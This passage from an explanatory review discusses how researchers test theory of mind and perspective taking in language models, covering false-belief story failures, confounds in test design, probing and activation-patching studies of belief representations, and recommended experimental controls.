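These models handled most of the changes that GPT-3.5 had failed on. The two they failed both involve an object in plain view. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. In its reasoning, Claude classified this as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene.

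The wording may also explain the failures. The story says that Adu enters the room and doesn't know what happened there, but it omits the sentence in Ullman's version that says the character looks around. A reader could reasonably think the question is about where Adu would look first, before he notices the flower. The researchers report no human scores for these stories, so the scores of zero are weak evidence of a missing ability.

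Claude did better with reasoning than without it. Without reasoning, it said that a man would believe a false label he had just written, but it corrected the answer when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new ability.

Some other results they cite complicate this conclusion. On a reworded version of the ToMi stories, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high increased its accuracy on false beliefs from 62.5% to 99.5% but reduced its accuracy on true beliefs from 65.5% to 28.5%. Its average was 64% at both settings. The extra reasoning seems to have made it more inclined to treat every character as mistaken.

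### Failing despite the ability

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failed test always means a missing ability. They describe three kinds of outside influence that can lower a language model's score:

- The task may require something extra. Models often seem to know less grammar when asked which of two sentences is better English than when researchers compare the probabilities the models give to the sentences. The direct question also requires a model to make a judgement about language.
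- The model may not be able to do enough computation before it answers. Some problems need several steps in sequence, which a model can't complete if it has to answer immediately.
- Another process may interfere. A small network can learn a general method for a kind of addition and still make mistakes, because answers it memorized earlier compete with the method.

A model may do badly on a perspective-taking test because it misreads a picture, runs out of room to reason, or answers from its own view even though the director's is available to it. The answer format can also raise or lower scores. Shapira and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 79% on questions about everyday social situations when it just picked an option and 72% when it reasoned first. On the ToMi stories, it scored 70% when it just picked an option and 73% when it reasoned first.

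The wording of a story can mislead a model too. In one altered story, a hard drive is "confusingly" labelled as video, and an engineer's boss then tells her that it contains audio files and that she should ignore the label. Hu and colleagues point out that the word "confusingly" suggests somebody will be confused. They also cite an experiment in which people did worse on altered stories, although the models still scored significantly lower than people.

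A low score can be hard to interpret, as in the animated-triangles test that Zhang and colleagues gave to the same nine models as their Director Task. The models had to describe films in which, for example, one triangle mocks or persuades another. On a five-point scale of how much intention the descriptions contained, typical adults in an earlier study averaged 4.3 and the models 2.3. Even Gemini 3.0 Pro, which made no mistakes in the Director Task, scored below the adult average. But the models saw each film as a grid of 16 still frames, and language models scored their descriptions, which could explain part of the gap.

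Researchers can remove such obstacles, but doing so may give away the answer. Shapira and colleagues compare this risk to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner. Telling a model to first list what a character saw and then answer carries the same risk.

### Matching answers or matching computations

Researchers also disagree about what a pass would have to show. Hu and colleagues describe a test as a mapping from an observed action, A, to a mental state, M. People get from one to the other by some computation, f, and a model by another, f′:

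- people: M = f(A)
- model: M′ = f′(A)

A researcher can ask whether an agent's answers match a person's (M′ = M) or whether its computations do (f′ = f). A stronger claim is that the computation also works like a theory, using a general model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions to reason backwards from an action to its causes. Hu and colleagues argue that many disputes arise because one side is talking about answers and the other about computations. They favour studying computations because no test can cover every situation in which people think about other minds.

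Their example is a robot that an engineer has programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows self-recognition by touching a mark on its own face. Passing wouldn't prove that the robot recognizes itself, nor would it prove that the test is useless for children. Ullman similarly argues that theory-of-mind tests can be valid for children and still provide little evidence about language models, which have learned from far more text than children have and probably work differently.

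Millière and Rathkopf warn against the opposite mistake, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism," of treating any difference from the human method as a sign that the ability is missing. They care about how general and flexible the method is. A network that has learned a general way to add can therefore add, even if people do it differently, while one that relies on an enormous table of memorized sums can't.

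Both papers reject the lookup table, but they disagree about general methods that people don't use. In perspective taking, for example, people seem to imagine themselves turning, while a program can use the rotation formula. If the program gets the right view from every position, it would be odd to deny that it has worked out what the other agent sees, so generality is the better standard for deciding whether an agent has the ability. Whether the computation is human-like still matters to a psychologist who wants to use a model to study people. It also matters for predicting mistakes, because an unfamiliar method may fail where people would not.

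### Beliefs inside a network

Looking inside a network can help show which method it uses. Linear probes, like those used on the feeding-contest agents, can find information in a network, but Millière and Rathkopf caution that this information may have little effect on what the network does. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change its internal activity and see whether its answers change.

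Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, did both with Mistral-7B, a small language model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. The researchers paired each story with a statement, such as that the pitcher contains oat milk. They then trained probes to predict whether the statement was true in fact and whether Noor believed it:

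ŷ = σ(xW + b)

Here x is the activity of one attention head, a part of the network that moves information between words. W and b are numbers the probe learns, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Probes could predict what was actually true from the activity of many heads. They could not predict the character's belief from most heads, but for a group in the middle layers they did so with over 80% accuracy.

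The researchers then shifted the heads' activity in various directions while the model was answering questions about what characters believed. The table shows how often the model answered correctly.

| Shift in activity | True beliefs | False beliefs | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
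| Away from "it is true in fact" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Shifting the model's activity towards "the character believes it" had almost no effect, even though probes could read that information. The last shift doubled the false-belief score, so the model's answers depend on something related to the difference between the two views. That shift also made the model worse on true beliefs, so it may have worked partly by making every character seem mistaken. But the gain was much larger than the loss, so this can't be the only effect. When the model had to predict what a character would do, the same shift raised its false-belief score only from 30% to 41%.

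Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps in more detail, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model seems to answer in two steps:

1. It labels each character, container and drink as first or second. It uses the labels for Carla and the cup to find the label of the drink that goes with them, which is "second".
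2. It uses that label to look back at the second drink and retrieve the word "coffee".

To test this, the researchers ran the model on another story with new drinks and the characters in the opposite order. The correct answer was now tea, the first drink in that story. They copied the model's internal state just before this answer into its run on the original story. Copying the state from a layer after layer 56 changed the answer from coffee to tea in all 80 cases, so the state already contained the word. Copying it from a layer between 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, which wasn't the right answer to either question. The copied state must have carried the label "first", which the model then used to look up the first drink in the original story.

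This is strong evidence that the model uses these labels, because the researchers' account predicted an answer that would otherwise be surprising. It is weaker evidence about false beliefs, because Carla is right about her cup and the model only has to track who filled what. The researchers also found that when a story says one character can observe another, the model creates another label and uses it to add to what the observer knows, which is closer to the updating rule for knowledge. They report the same mechanism in BigToM, the set of stories that Zhu and colleagues used, which does include false beliefs.

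*Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that looks for mechanisms inside other models. In the small Pythia models, it found two separate groups of attention heads involved in reasoning about beliefs. Errors in coordinating the two groups resembled egocentric errors and altercentric interference. Adjusting these heads improved scores by 15.3%, 8.8% and 3.5% in three models of increasing size, while hints in the prompt improved scores by at most 3.1%. The benefit was smallest in the largest model, so it may not carry over to much bigger ones.

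*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) uses a different intervention on two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. It blocks the model's access to one paragraph of a story while the model answers, and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. The paragraph counts as critical if the answer's probability falls below about 37% of its original value. This can show whether an answer depends on the part of the story that determines the character's belief.

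Interventions can also give misleading results. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites research showing that results from copying internal states can vary substantially with the method and measure used. A finding is more convincing if it holds across several stories and methods.

### Controls for a convincing test

No single control rules out every false pass and false failure, so a convincing test needs several.

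- Perceptual checks ask what is in the scene and which way the other agent faces. In the Rotating Figure Task by Prunty and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini remained poor at reading the figure's direction even without the ambiguous pictures. Some of its errors may therefore have nothing to do with perspective.
- Matched trials with a shared view are needed because a model that fails even when both agents see the same thing probably has trouble with the task itself. True-belief stories serve a similar purpose, and they expose models that treat every character as mistaken.
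- Intermediate angles expose models that can only keep or swap left and right. In their Director Task, Prunty and colleagues also varied whether a request used the director's point of view or the model's, so a model that always swapped left and right would fail.
- Unseen combinations of events, positions and beliefs make memorized answers less useful. The new items should also rule out shortcuts. *Beyond Belief Nesting* separates out nested questions that a model could get right by giving an object's actual location or by answering a shorter question.
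- A non-social version replaces the other agent with a chair or an empty viewpoint. If a model fails this version too, the geometry may be the problem.
- Human baselines should use the same items, because people don't always give the expected answer, as the violin story showed. The conditions should match as well. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study of complicated sentences in which people beat language models after receiving instructions and practice. When another researcher gave models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.
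- Tests should measure action as well as answers to questions, because the two can come apart in either direction. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan actions that would give other agents particular beliefs, without persuading them through conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants did. For some models, a wrong answer to a related question predicted failure on the task, but for GPT-5 this relationship broke down.
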